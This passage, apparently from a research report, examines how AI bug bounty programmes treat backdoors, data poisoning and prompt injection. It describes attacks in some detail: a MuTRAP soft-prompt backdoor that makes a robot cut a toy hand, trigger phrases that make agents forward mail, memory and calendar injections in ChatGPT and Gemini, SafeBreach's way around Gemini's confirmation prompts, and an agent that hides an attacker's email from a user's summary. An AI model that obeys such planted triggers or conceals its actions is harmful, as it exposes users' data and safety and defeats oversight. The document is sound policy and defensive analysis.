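A slight political slant in a widely used chatbot does little to any one user. In a hypothetical case where 10 million people read slanted answers and one in 10,000 changes their vote as a result, 1,000 votes change, but none of those voters could show that the chatbot was responsible. Google's table row on training data fits this kind of attack well, since someone has influenced what victims read in their own sessions, but the condition that a victim's account or data must change excludes it.

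In a post on abuse rewards, Google (2020) said that its panels consider the severity of a problem and the number of users it affects. The later abuse rules also include the size of the user base at risk. But a panel can weigh the number of users only after a report has qualified, and a report of a slant that reaches millions may not qualify.

Google's condition has a good practical justification. Das and colleagues could measure the slant they planted because they had a clean version of the same model for comparison. An outside researcher studying a vendor-run model has no clean version, so if she finds that its answers about a politician are negative, she can't tell whether the cause is ordinary training text, the company's choices or deliberate poisoning. Paying for each report of a slanted answer would mostly produce political arguments.

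Google's rules for its Maps service suggest a better approach. The abuse programme pays for a technique that uses large numbers of fake reviews to manipulate a business's rating undetected, but not for merely pointing out a business with suspicious ratings. The equivalent for AI would be to pay for a demonstrated way of getting poisoned text past training-data filters, and to leave individual slanted answers to the feedback function. Nobody's account changes in the Maps example either, so Google already accepts that misleading information can merit a reward when the researcher shows how an attacker produces it.

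### The robot that cut a toy hand

Physical injury fits the condition even less well than misleading text does. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in systems that use language models to plan a robot's actions.

A robot of this kind sends a request such as "make coffee" to a model on a central server, which returns a list of steps. Developers can adapt the model to kitchen work without retraining it by training a "soft prompt", a small set of numbers that the system adds to each request. Al Nahian and colleagues put the backdoor in the soft prompt and left the central model unchanged. Their attacker either supplies poisoned training data for the soft prompt or has access to its training process.

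Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven open models, each with two triggers. The payload was a plan to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. The attack success rate was between 97.3% and 100%, and the models almost never produced harmful steps without a trigger. The rate includes partial credit for each malicious step, so the share of plans that ended in an injury could be lower. With three equally weighted steps, an average of 97.3% means that at most 8.1% of the triggered plans lacked a step and at least about 92% were complete.

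The choice of triggers mattered when there were many of them. With ten triggers picked by hand or at random, other words in the same position set off the attack up to 71.6% of the time. An automated search for better triggers reduced this to 2.5%. People would probably soon notice a backdoor in a robot if other words set it off that often, but one with the improved triggers would be much harder to notice.

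The team also used a real robot arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife, toy fruit and a toy hand. When someone asked it to "serve apple herical", where "herical" was the trigger, it put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the hand. The experiments show that a planning backdoor can produce movements that a real robot can carry out, but they covered only household tasks and no proprietary models, so they don't show that a vendor's own model has this problem.

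If such a robot injured its owner, the owner's account and files could remain unchanged, so Google's condition wouldn't be met. Google's bounty is for online services, and the robot's maker should limit what the arm can do. But if the injury happened because someone had tampered with the model, the model's vendor needs to know as urgently as it would about a deleted email.

MuTRAP would also raise a question about ownership if the central model belonged to Google. The planning system as a whole would have a backdoor, but the model that Google owned and operated would be clean, and the tampered soft prompt might come from the robot's maker or a contractor. Press coverage can obscure where the tampering occurs. gHale (2026), in *AI Robots Fall Prey to Trigger Words*, says the researchers inserted a trigger word into a language model, but also quotes Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the team, as saying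 that an attacker wouldn't need access to the model, which matches the paper.

### Eight payloads under the 2023 condition

The table below assumes that someone has planted each behaviour in a model that Google owns and operates, and that a specific input triggers it reliably. The only remaining question is whether the behaviour changes a victim's account or data.

| What the payload does | Victim | Change to the victim's account or data | In scope in 2023? |
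|---|---|---|---|
| Shows rude text to the attacker | None | None | No |
| Shows a victim a false summary of her mail | The reader | None | No |
| Deletes a victim's mail | The mailbox owner | Messages disappear | Yes |
| Leaks a victim's mail | The mailbox owner | Only if the leak alters the account, for example by sending a message | Depends on the route |
| Lets an attacker's message through a spam filter | The recipient | The message lands in the inbox instead of the spam folder | Arguable |
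| Writes insecure code that a victim accepts | The code's owner | The code goes into the victim's files | Probably |
| Makes a robot injure someone | The injured person | None | No |
| Gives millions of users slightly slanted political answers | The users | None | No |

Whether the spam filter case meets the condition is arguable. The filter's output decides where Google stores the message, but one could equally say that the filter failed to act and that the attacker made the only change by sending the message. Google's table also covers a similar flaw, in which an attacker finds an input that reliably fools a security control. A report of that flaw can qualify without any change to a victim's account or data. A spam filter is plausibly a security control, so a string that someone found could qualify more easily than one that someone planted, even though the planted string is evidence of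 a more serious problem. A researcher who can't tell which kind of string it is would do well to describe the effect and let Google investigate the cause.

When a model produces insecure code, it may be unclear who makes the change. A coding agent that writes directly to the victim's files easily meets the condition. If the victim reads a suggestion and clicks "accept", Google could argue that she made the change herself, but that argument is weak when the attacker designed the code to look normal, because her approval is then part of the attack. The researcher can verify the damage by showing that the accepted code lets an intruder into a test system.

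### The programme that Google launched in October 2025

In October 2025 Google moved AI reports from the abuse programme to a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program. TechRadar lists eight categories, labelled S1, S2 and A1 to A6, where the letters appear to stand for security and abuse. The most serious, S1, covers attacks that modify a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". This category keeps the old condition but also requires the change to matter for security, so an insult in a saved chat would no longer qualify just for changing the victim's data.

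Leaks have their own category, so they can qualify without changing a victim's account or data. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $15,000 for leaking sensitive data, both in flagship products such as Gemini and in the next tier down. A leak from a product in the lowest tier can earn up to $10,000. The top reward for changing a victim's account or data is $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in the second tier. Google therefore still values some of these changes more highly than leaks, but the difference is now in the size of the reward.

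Other categories include theft of a model's parameters, lasting denial of service, and manipulation of the stored context that another user's assistant relies on. One panel reviews every report and pays the highest reward available under either the security or the abuse table, so a researcher shouldn't lose money by choosing the wrong label.

Jailbreaks and "alignment issues" still belong in product feedback. An alignment issue is, roughly, a model behaving in ways its developers didn't intend, and a backdoor that only produces text looks just like one from the outside. If a chatbot gives a false answer whenever a message contains the brass heron sentence, the person who reports it will probably use the feedback function, even though an attacker may have planted the behaviour.

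SecurityWeek also reports that prompt injections are out of scope, but heise online's *Google: AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* reports that hidden injections qualify if they change a victim's account. This is probably because Google now classifies reports by what the attack achieves, so an injection alone earns nothing but its effect may qualify. If so, a backdoor that deletes or leaks mail should qualify even if the rules don't mention backdoors.

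It isn't clear whether Google's rules still include the 2023 wording. Kotsovinos and Flynn don't mention backdoors in their announcement, and SecurityWeek and TechRadar don't include them in their lists of categories. The Effective Altruism Forum post covers each of Google's categories and has no row for backdoors or poisoned training data, though it has a general category for other security or abuse issues, which Google rewards at its discretion. These are all summaries, so the full rules may still contain the wording.

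The uncertainty makes little practical difference when mail is deleted or leaked. It matters more for a researcher who finds a way to poison Google's training data but can't show how the resulting model would affect anyone. She would have to rely on Google's discretion, and the 2023 row wouldn't have covered her finding either without a state change.

In any case, the rewards may motivate few people to look for backdoors. Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports by the time it launched the programme. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports over $400,000 in rewards from one invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo that April, so most of the money seems to have gone to a small group of invited researchers.

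### How agents widen the condition

The 2023 condition covers more attacks each time Google gives a model another tool, even if its wording stays the same. Suppose a planted phrase makes a model write an insult. In a chatbot, the victim reads the insult and nothing else happens. If the same model answers an accountant's mail automatically, the same phrase makes it send the insult to a client in her name, and the sent message is a state change.

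False information can lead to a state change in the same way. If a chatbot gives the accountant the wrong bank details, the attacker gets paid only if she acts on them. An agent with permission to edit her supplier records can save the wrong details itself, so the next payment goes to the attacker. The original objection, that people act on false output, then matters less, because software takes more of the actions and Google can check what it changed.

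Some physical effects that attackers cause through agents also meet the condition. heise online describes an attacker who tampers with an event in Google Calendar so that the victim's smart shutters open or the lights go on and off. A smart-home system typically stores whether the shutters are open or closed, so moving them changes the victim's data. A robot that injured someone might qualify for the same reason if the victim's account recorded its movements. The record would be an odd basis for a decision, since the injury matters far more. The phrase "clear security impact" is a better guide, because open shutters can help a burglar regardless of what the account records.

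A vendor therefore can't assume that its first classification of a triggered behaviour will last. If Google had filed the brass heron insult as a content issue while the model could only chat, it would need to reopen the report before connecting that model to anyone's email. A researcher should test a suspicious trigger in the product with the widest permissions, because a trigger that only produces a strange sentence in the chatbot may delete a message in the email assistant, which Google can verify.

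## How other companies' bug bounty rules draw the line

Google's 2023 condition depends on what happens to a victim's account or data. Microsoft rates a planted behaviour by who receives the model's output and largely ignores what it contains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use other tests, and none of them mentions backdoors in its public bounty rules.

### Microsoft rates poisoning by who is affected

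Microsoft puts AI flaws into three groups. In inference manipulation, an attacker changes the model's response to a particular request without changing the model itself, as in prompt injection. In model manipulation, the attacker interferes with training. In inferential information disclosure, the attacker works out something confidential, such as a training record, from the model's answers.

Microsoft classifies a backdoor from poisoned training as model manipulation, which it rates only as Critical or Low. Poisoning is Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users or generates content that they see directly, and Low if only the attacker is affected. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but its poisoning entry has no criterion for what the payload does.

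Suppose the brass heron sentence makes a chatbot give the accountant the wrong deadline for a tax return. The backdoor doesn't change her account or files, so it doesn't meet Google's condition. Under Microsoft's table it is Critical, because a user other than the attacker sees the content. A slight political slant in answers to millions of people would be Critical for the same reason. A planted phrase that only switches a chatbot from English to French would also be Critical if the table is read literally. A backdoor that gives the attacker weapons instructions in their own session is Low.

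Microsoft's test can therefore give the top rating to a trivial payload, and Google's can miss a serious one that leaves no trace in an account. Overrating a trivial payload seems the better error when deciding how fast staff should respond, because even a harmless planted phrase is evidence of tampering.

Microsoft is much less strict about prompt injection than about planted triggers. It rates a planted trigger that makes the assistant give the accountant the wrong deadline as Critical. If hidden instructions in the stranger's email cause the same error, Microsoft treats it as a content-related issue and assesses it under its responsible AI principles. Prompt injection gets a security rating only if the attacker can take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf. The rating is Critical if the user doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the user has to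 click.

When Microsoft introduced the table in 2023, it applied much the same test to prompt injection and poisoning. According to *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, a manipulated response was more severe if other users saw it or if it influenced decisions about them. By November 2024 the company had rewritten the prompt injection entry around security impact, but it still rated poisoning by who was affected. Microsoft doesn't explain why, but a plausible justification is that an injection changes one response, while poisoning changes the model for everyone who uses it.

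### What a researcher has to show Microsoft

In 2023 Microsoft also said that proof of poisoning requires a demonstrable effect on the final model that wouldn't exist without the poisoning. A backdoor qualifies if it persists into the final model and specific inputs can trigger it.

Outsiders will struggle to show this. A researcher who has slipped text into a training dataset can't see whether the backdoor survives the rest of training. Souly and colleagues didn't establish that even for models they trained themselves. A researcher who has found a trigger in a live product can't show how the model would have behaved without poisoning. Microsoft's entry describes an "ability to poison the model", so it fits a security gap in the training process better than a trigger phrase someone has found.

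When the payload leaks mail, she doesn't need evidence of poisoning. She can report the message as an altered input that exposes another user's data, which Microsoft rates Critical regardless of the model's history. She can't report a wrong deadline this way, so without evidence of poisoning it counts as a content issue.

When someone changes a model's weights after training, Microsoft applies its existing definitions, such as "Tampering", which also cover ordinary software. This makes sense, because the flaw is whatever let the intruder write to the stored file. But two backdoors with the same trigger and payload could get different ratings depending on whether the attacker acted before or after training ended. Companies often fine-tune a model again after releasing it, so it may be unclear when training ended.

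A backdoored checkpoint from a supplier is harder to classify. Marshall and colleagues' 2019 guide has a separate entry for attacks on published models that other developers reuse, but Microsoft's severity table does not. The classification may therefore depend on whether the supplier's copy was poisoned in training or edited later, which Microsoft might not know.

The latest public version of the table seems to be from November 2024, though Microsoft reserves the right to change its classifications at any time.

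### OpenAI's bounty for hijacked agents

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty for AI risks that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It complements the company's Security Bug Bounty. Staff can move reports between the two programs, so a researcher loses little by submitting to the wrong one.

OpenAI's most relevant category, third-party prompt injection, covers "attacker text" that reliably hijacks a victim's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive information. Despite the category's name, the description also fits the brass heron sentence, which is attacker text that makes an agent leak mail. The leak qualifies even if it doesn't change the accountant's account.

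The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The brass heron sentence easily passes, at 92%, but the threshold excludes some dangerous triggers, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. A trigger that works one time in five would not qualify, and neither, probably, would the best one that Hu and colleagues planted, which works in very roughly 8% of runs.

OpenAI doesn't specify the number of attempts, which matters for triggers near the 50% threshold. A trigger that works 60% of the time has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in 10 attempts, but only about a 2% chance of succeeding fewer than 50 times in 100. A researcher with a trigger like this is better off running 100 attempts.

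OpenAI has another category for harmful agent actions that it hasn't listed. Reports in this category must show plausible and material harm, but OpenAI sets no minimum for how often the trigger must work, so a less reliable trigger might qualify.

A backdoor that only produces text is much less likely to qualify for a bounty. OpenAI's programme excludes jailbreaks, although the company sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. The programme also excludes ways around its content policy that have no demonstrable safety or abuse impact, and gives rude language as an example. A backdoor that makes ChatGPT insult people when a prompt contains a trigger phrase would almost certainly earn nothing.

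OpenAI may reward flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Planted bank details might qualify. A false account number on an invoice is a fairly direct path to harm, but the remedy is harder to specify. Blocking one sentence would be a discrete step, though it would leave the behaviour in the weights, and an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI could remove it.

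The programme has no named category for backdoors or poisoned training data. A researcher who finds a way into OpenAI's training data but can't show that it affects an agent would probably have to rely on the same clause or try the security programme.

### Anthropic separates code from model behaviour

Anthropic limits its public bug bounty to vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. Its policy of 7 May 2026 excludes issues with "model content and responses", including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives an email address for reporting them. The policy does not mention poisoning or backdoors. Anthropic has closed its older disclosure programme and sends researchers to the bounty instead.

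Anthropic's policy leaves it unclear where the brass heron report would go if the email assistant were Anthropic's. The model's response, a command to forward the mail, causes the leak, so the exclusion could apply. But Anthropic's examples of excluded issues mostly involve text that somebody reads, and Anthropic begins the policy by calling the security of user data a top priority.

How the attacker planted the backdoor could also matter. Anthropic excludes compromises that involve an insider, which could cover an employee who edits the weights. It also excludes dependency hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an outside software package that a product uses. A poisoned dataset from a supplier is arguably similar. These exclusions may mainly be meant to discourage researchers from recruiting staff or tampering with other people's packages. Anthropic can make exceptions to them.

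Claude Code, a coding agent, has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on, not a vulnerability. Anthropic could cite this rule if a planted trigger made the agent write malicious code in that mode. However, a user who accepts the risk of an agent's mistakes hasn't obviously accepted the risk of a planted attack.

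Anthropic pays for some model behaviour through a separate scheme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must get past the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters around the model, and reveal detailed information about biological threats. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic's programme has no category for backdoors, but a planted phrase that makes the model answer every forbidden question is a universal jailbreak, so it could qualify. The phrase would also have to get past the classifiers, which the attacker may not have poisoned. If it did, Anthropic could pay $35,000 for a backdoor that Microsoft would rate Low because it affects only the attacker's session. Anthropic's programme would pay nothing for a phrase that makes Claude give other people false bank details.

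### Meta's broad wording

Meta opened its bounty to generative AI in 2023. In 2024 it gave researchers more detail about which reports on its language models were in scope, according to *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). On its scope page, Meta asks for reports that demonstrate "integral privacy or security issues" with those models. It gives one example, extracting training data, and doesn't define "integral" or mention poisoning or backdoors.

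Leaked mail is plainly a privacy issue, so the brass heron report should qualify. A report of deleted mail would probably qualify too, as a security issue. A report of false bank details might or might not. Meta considers the number of vulnerable users when it sets a reward. This would help a researcher whose trigger affects a widely used assistant, but only if Meta first accepts the trigger as a security bug.

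Eligibility also depends on who runs the model. Meta excludes most applications that it doesn't own or control. If a small firm runs an email assistant on Llama 4, a flaw in the assistant is normally outside Meta's bounty, even if it comes from a backdoor in the weights that Meta published. A researcher could try reporting the backdoor as a flaw in Llama itself, because Meta's wording covers its language models as well as its apps.

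A researcher would have little idea of her chances of being paid for a report. Meta received nearly 10,000 reports of all kinds in 2024 and paid for nearly 600, or about 6%. With clearer rules on planted behaviour, she could at least judge whether a report was worth writing.

### Bugcrowd and 0DIN

Many companies run their bounties through a platform such as Bugcrowd, which publishes a list of common flaws with a default priority for each, from P1 (most urgent) to P5. In version 1.12, in December 2023, Bugcrowd added flaws specific to language models and rated both training data poisoning and prompt injection P1. At the time, its definition of prompt injection included jailbreaks that use role play. Both flaws were still P1 in version 1.15 (Bugcrowd, 2025).

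Version 1.17 of Bugcrowd's list, dated August 2025 in its *Changelogs*, names backdoors explicitly. The entry "Backdoor Injection / Bias Manipulation", under training data poisoning, has priority P1. By then the only entry under prompt injection was leakage of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), at P2. A copy of the list is in the software library *bugcrowd-vrt 1.17.0* on docs.rs. Bugcrowd's notes on versions 1.18 and 1.19.1 mention no changes to the AI category, so backdoors are probably still P1.

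Wrong factual information is P4, so false bank details are P1 if somebody planted them and P4 if the model made them up. Microsoft's table has a similar gap. The list doesn't specify what evidence of planting a researcher needs. It also puts bias in the same entry as backdoors, so a planted political slant gets the same default priority as a trigger that leaks mail. These priorities are only defaults, and a company that uses Bugcrowd still decides what its own programme covers.

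0DIN, a bounty run by Mozilla, pays for flaws in other companies' AI products. It separates flaws in applications from flaws in models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* sets out three kinds of application flaw:

| What the attacker makes the application do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Disclose private data | $1,000 to $5,000 |
| Change or delete data | $2,500 to $7,500 |
| Run code or commands | $5,000 to $15,000 |

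The brass heron leak looks like the first kind, but 0DIN describes these flaws as prompt injections and asks whether the attacker can achieve "arbitrary" access. A backdoor that always forwards the last month of mail gives the attacker only the access they chose when they planted it. The backdoor by Hu and colleagues comes closer to arbitrary access because the attacker can rewrite the downloaded script at any time.

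If an attack affects only a model's output, 0DIN treats it as a model flaw. Jailbreaks earn between $500 and $1,000, but "content manipulation" earns $5,000, as much as the worst leak. 0DIN defines content manipulation as injecting harmful or misleading elements into data that a model consumes or produces. Because models consume training data, the category could cover poisoning, though 0DIN doesn't say so. However, 0DIN can't repair another company's model, so a payment from 0DIN doesn't show that the vendor will accept the report.

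### What 264 disclosure policies show

Most AI companies have much less detailed rules, or none. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies with substantial AI products, drawn from lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and the standard file where websites list a security contact. They found no way to report a vulnerability at 96 companies (36%). Of all the companies, 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a policy but paid nothing, and the rest offered only a contact address or similar channel.

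Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies that supply models did better, at 48%. Two of the researchers separately classified 100 passages from these policies and agreed closely, and one of them then classified the rest. They counted how often policies put each type of flaw in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
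| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

At most seven of the 264 companies take any position on poisoning in their policies, so a typical vendor's rules give no guidance to someone who finds a backdoor planted that way.

The percentages are less reliable than they look because the counts are small. Data poisoning is in scope in 86% of the policies that mention it, but that figure would drop to 71% if one company changed its policy. The companies that mention poisoning are also probably not typical, since they have already thought about AI flaws.

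The contrast with jailbreaks is somewhat stronger evidence. Policies mention poisoning and jailbreaks 18 times in total, nine times as in scope and nine times as out of scope. If companies treated both types alike, at least six of the seven poisoning mentions would be in scope by chance only about one time in forty. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because one company can appear in both rows and the table allows many other comparisons. But the reasons companies give for their exclusions also support the contrast. Piao and colleagues found that eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said that the behaviour was expected, and five said that they couldn't reproduce the effect. These objections often apply to jailbreaks, but they hardly apply to a trigger that reliably leaks a stranger's mail.

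Counts of "in scope" policies also leave out the conditions those policies set. Piao and colleagues quote Google's state-change condition as an example of how a policy can specify which cases it covers. A company can therefore accept poisoning in principle and still reject most backdoors that only produce text. The counts also don't show whether a company wants reports of triggers in a live model or only of ways to tamper with its training data.

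The study covers policies up to August 2025, so it predates both Google's new AI programme and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. Bug bounty rules for AI change quickly. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and 2025, and Microsoft made the most.

### Two backdoors under seven sets of rules

Suppose that poisoned training data causes the brass heron behaviour, that the sentence triggers it 92% of the time, and that the company concerned owns and runs both the model and the assistant. For Bugcrowd and 0DIN, suppose the assistant is a product their programmes cover. In one version of the case, the assistant emails the accountant's messages to a stranger. In the other, it only shows her a summary with false bank details. Most of the rules don't mention backdoors, so several entries below are judgements about how staff would probably apply them.

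| Rules | Forwards her mail | Shows false bank details | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | In scope, because sending a message changes her account | Out of scope | Whether the wording is still in force |
| Microsoft | Critical | Critical | Without proof of poisoning, the false details become a content issue |
| OpenAI | In scope, as a hijacked agent | Case by case | Whether a remedy is "discrete" |
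| Anthropic | Unclear | Probably out of scope | Whether an agent's action counts as a model response |
| Meta | Probably in scope, as a privacy issue | Unclear | What "integral" means |
| Bugcrowd | P1 | P1 if planted, P4 if merely wrong | What each client chooses to cover |
| 0DIN | Probably in scope, for up to $5,000 | Probably in scope, for $5,000 | Whether a fixed payload is "arbitrary" access |

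## Hidden instructions stored in an assistant's memory or files

Suppose two accountants use email assistants from different vendors, and both assistants forward a month of mail when they read the brass heron sentence. The first does so because someone poisoned its model's training data. The second runs on a clean model, but its memory contains a note with an instruction to forward the mail whenever that sentence appears. An attacker planted the note a month earlier by sending the accountant an email with hidden text. Both assistants respond to the sentence 92% of the time and otherwise work normally.

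The second case has every element of a backdoor except a tampered model, so it seems fair to say the backdoor is in the assistant rather than in its model.

### How saved text affects later conversations

An assistant's memory feature saves text outside the model's weights and adds it to the model's input in later conversations. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) lists three kinds of saved information: a user's preferences, details of past work, and standing instructions, such as always replying formally. Standing instructions are the most useful to an attacker because the model is meant to follow them.

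An attacker usually needs a prompt injection to plant a note, but not to trigger it later. The brass heron message can be as harmless as before, because the malicious instruction is already in the memory. The attacker also doesn't need to train anything. They can write the trigger and the payload in plain English, whereas poisoning training data may take hundreds of documents.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) shows that an attacker can alter an agent's memory without the user seeing it. The researchers ran the AI agent OpenClaw on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and gave it four unread emails, including one from an attacker posing as the owner writing a note to self. When the user asked for a summary over the chat service Discord, the agent saved the attacker's text to its permanent profile of the user and left that email out of the summary. Discord displayed the chat but not the agent's file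 operations. This was a single successful run, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

Attackers can use other stored text in the same way, including calendar entries, a company's shared documents, and the rules files that give coding assistants standing instructions for a project. Some of this text reaches the model more reliably than the rest. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) points out that an instruction in a calendar entry takes effect only if the assistant retrieves that entry, which isn't guaranteed.

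### The two assistants compared

| | Behaviour in the weights | Behaviour in a saved note |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed | Everyone who uses the model | Usually one account, or a whole team if it shares the file |
| How long it lasts | Until the vendor repairs or replaces the model | Until someone deletes the note, even if the vendor replaces the model |
| Who can inspect the cause | The vendor, with difficulty | The user, if the product displays its saved notes, and the vendor |
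| How to remove it | Retrain or replace the model | Delete the note |

The saved note is more serious than it looks in the first row. An attacker can plant the same note in another account by sending another email, so the number of victims depends mostly on how many emails the attacker sends.

Outside researchers can test whether a saved note causes the behaviour by trying the brass heron sentence on a new account with no saved notes, or by turning the memory off and trying again. If the assistant still forwards the mail, a note in the first account's memory isn't the cause. The test can mislead if both accounts search the same document store, but it is much easier than finding out whether somebody planted a behaviour in the weights.

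### Should a definition of vulnerability care?

Both assistants should count as vulnerable, because the CVE definition doesn't depend on where a product stores the behaviour. The harm is also the same, since both accountants have lost a month of mail to a stranger.

The difference does matter when deciding what the weakness is. The first assistant's weakness is in its weights, while the second's is that a stranger's email can write to its memory. The note is only the result of an attacker exploiting that weakness, so deleting it protects one accountant but leaves all the vendor's other customers exposed. The second assistant also had its vulnerability before anyone planted a note, whereas the first model had no hidden behaviour until someone poisoned it.

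Flaws that let attackers store hidden instructions in an assistant's memory or files already get CVE IDs, although no ID is publicly known for a backdoor in a model's weights. Spring's *CVE-2026-41713* (2026) describes a flaw in Spring AI, a software library for building AI applications. A malicious user could insert text into an application's conversation memory and change how the model behaved later in the conversation. Spring rated the flaw high severity and released corrected versions. Its advisory doesn't mention leaked data or altered accounts, so manipulating the model's later behaviour was apparently enough to count as a vulnerability.

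Spring AI is an easy case because it is ordinary code with version numbers. A vulnerability record from 25 November 2026 is closer to the case of a vendor-run assistant, though it doesn't involve memory. It concerns Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted coding service, and appears under Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. An attacker could run commands in a customer's hosted workspace if the agent repeated certain text back to the user. The record lists Kiro Web as the affected product, although it also names several models with which this could happen, such as DeepSeek v3.2. It gives dates instead of version numbers, and according to the record, customers don't need to act.

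### ChatGPT's memory in 2024

Vendors have often classified reports about stored instructions according to the effect the researcher demonstrated. In May 2024 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, told OpenAI that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern.

Rehberger sent another report in June, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time the saved memory made ChatGPT's Mac app send everything the user typed, and every reply, to Rehberger's server, even in new conversations. The app leaked the text by loading an invisible image from the server, whose web address contained the text. OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024.

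OpenAI's fix stopped the leak, but according to Embrace The Red, a website could still make ChatGPT save arbitrary memories. Rehberger had reported the image trick in April 2023, and OpenAI had blocked it in the web version that December. The June report's new finding was that a memory could make this old leak permanent. Fixing the leak removed the worst effect of a planted memory, but such a memory could become just as dangerous again if someone found another way to get data out.

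### Gemini's memory and calendar

In December 2024 Rehberger reported a similar flaw to Google. Gemini generally wouldn't use its memory tool while it was processing outside text. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes a document that got round this by making Gemini wait until the user replied with an ordinary word such as "yes". Gemini then treated the reply as permission and saved false personal details. The document had made "yes" a trigger for that conversation, although nobody had tampered with the model's weights.

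Google classified the report as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, it explained that the attacker had to trick someone into summarising a malicious document, and that the memory feature "has limited impact on a user session". The likelihood rating is reasonable, particularly as Gemini notifies users when it saves a memory and lets them delete it. The reason for the impact rating is weaker, because a memory exists to affect later sessions and its effect on one session is a poor measure of the harm it can do.

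Two months later, Google responded very differently to the attacks in *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), some of which controlled devices in the victim's home. The attacks hid instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. Gemini read the title when the victim asked about upcoming events, then carried out the instruction when the victim said "thanks". In different demonstrations, it opened the windows, turned on the boiler, streamed the victim's video over Zoom, deleted calendar events, and leaked the titles of meetings.

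The attacker needed only the victim's email address, although some calendar settings block invitations from strangers. Nassi and colleagues described 14 scenarios and rated the risk of ten of them high or worse. They gave the lowest rating to disinformation, the only scenario that depended on long-term memory. They didn't demonstrate it, because a blog post had already done so.

They reported the attacks through Google's bug bounty on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days and began what it called a "focused, high-priority effort". It added confirmation steps for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and better detection of injected instructions. Google's statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the attacks had worked on its live products.

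SafeBreach, the security firm where Yair works, soon got past these defences with text messages that Gemini's voice assistant read from the phone's notifications. By then Google had blocked the delayed actions, apparently by checking whether a user's "yes" made sense as an answer to Gemini's last question. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how the attack made Gemini ask for permission in a way the user wouldn't notice, for example in a foreign language, and then ask a harmless question aloud. When the user answered the harmless question, Gemini treated the answer as the permission it had asked for.

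Unlike the calendar attacks, these attacks had lasting effects. Gemini permanently saved a false name for the user and scheduled a daily task to read out recent messages. The memory belongs to the user's Google account, so a message to a phone could affect what Gemini did on a laptop or a smart speaker. Asking users to confirm an action doesn't protect them if they can't tell what they are confirming. SafeBreach reported the attacks in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that improved filters blocked them.

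### Rules files and memory in coding assistants

Makers of coding assistants have been more inclined to hold the user responsible. In *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, Karliner (2025) hid instructions in a rules file using characters that people can't see but models can read. When a developer asked Cursor for a simple web page, it added a script from an attacker's site without mentioning it. Such a file affects everyone who works on the project, and often remains when others copy the project to build on it. Karliner calls this a "backdoor", though nobody changes the model's weights.

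Cursor replied that the risk was the user's responsibility, and it kept that position after seeing a more detailed demonstration. GitHub said users were responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions, but on 1 May 2025 it began showing a warning on files that contain hidden text. The warning was sensible because developers can't review instructions that are hidden from them.

A malicious project file can also produce an undisputed vulnerability. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* examined settings files that any contributor to a project can change. According to BeyondMachines' *Anthropic patched remote code execution and API theft flaws in Claude Code*, one flaw let such a file run commands before the user had given permission. It received the identifier CVE-2025-59536 and a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. Cursor's users, by contrast,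 could read the code and refuse to run it, but that defence weakens as developers let agents run code unsupervised.

A more recent case falls between these two. Researchers at Cisco built a software package that overwrote Claude Code's memory files after the user approved its installation. The agent then gave bad security advice in every project, even after a restart. For example, it recommended keeping a secret access key in a source file shared with other developers. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) calls the attack MemoryTrap and warns that one poisoned memory can also reach other users and agents.

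In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into its system prompt, so the model treated those lines as highly authoritative. Anthropic stopped this loading in version 2.1.50. But it told the researchers that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including any scripts running under that account, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

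Anthropic has a point, because a package that can overwrite the memory files can probably steal the user's other files too, so poisoning the memory gives the attacker little new access. But the bad advice continues after the user removes the package, and looks like guidance the user once gave. Anthropic's change reduces that danger whether or not the problem counts as a vulnerability.

### Companies that plant recommendations

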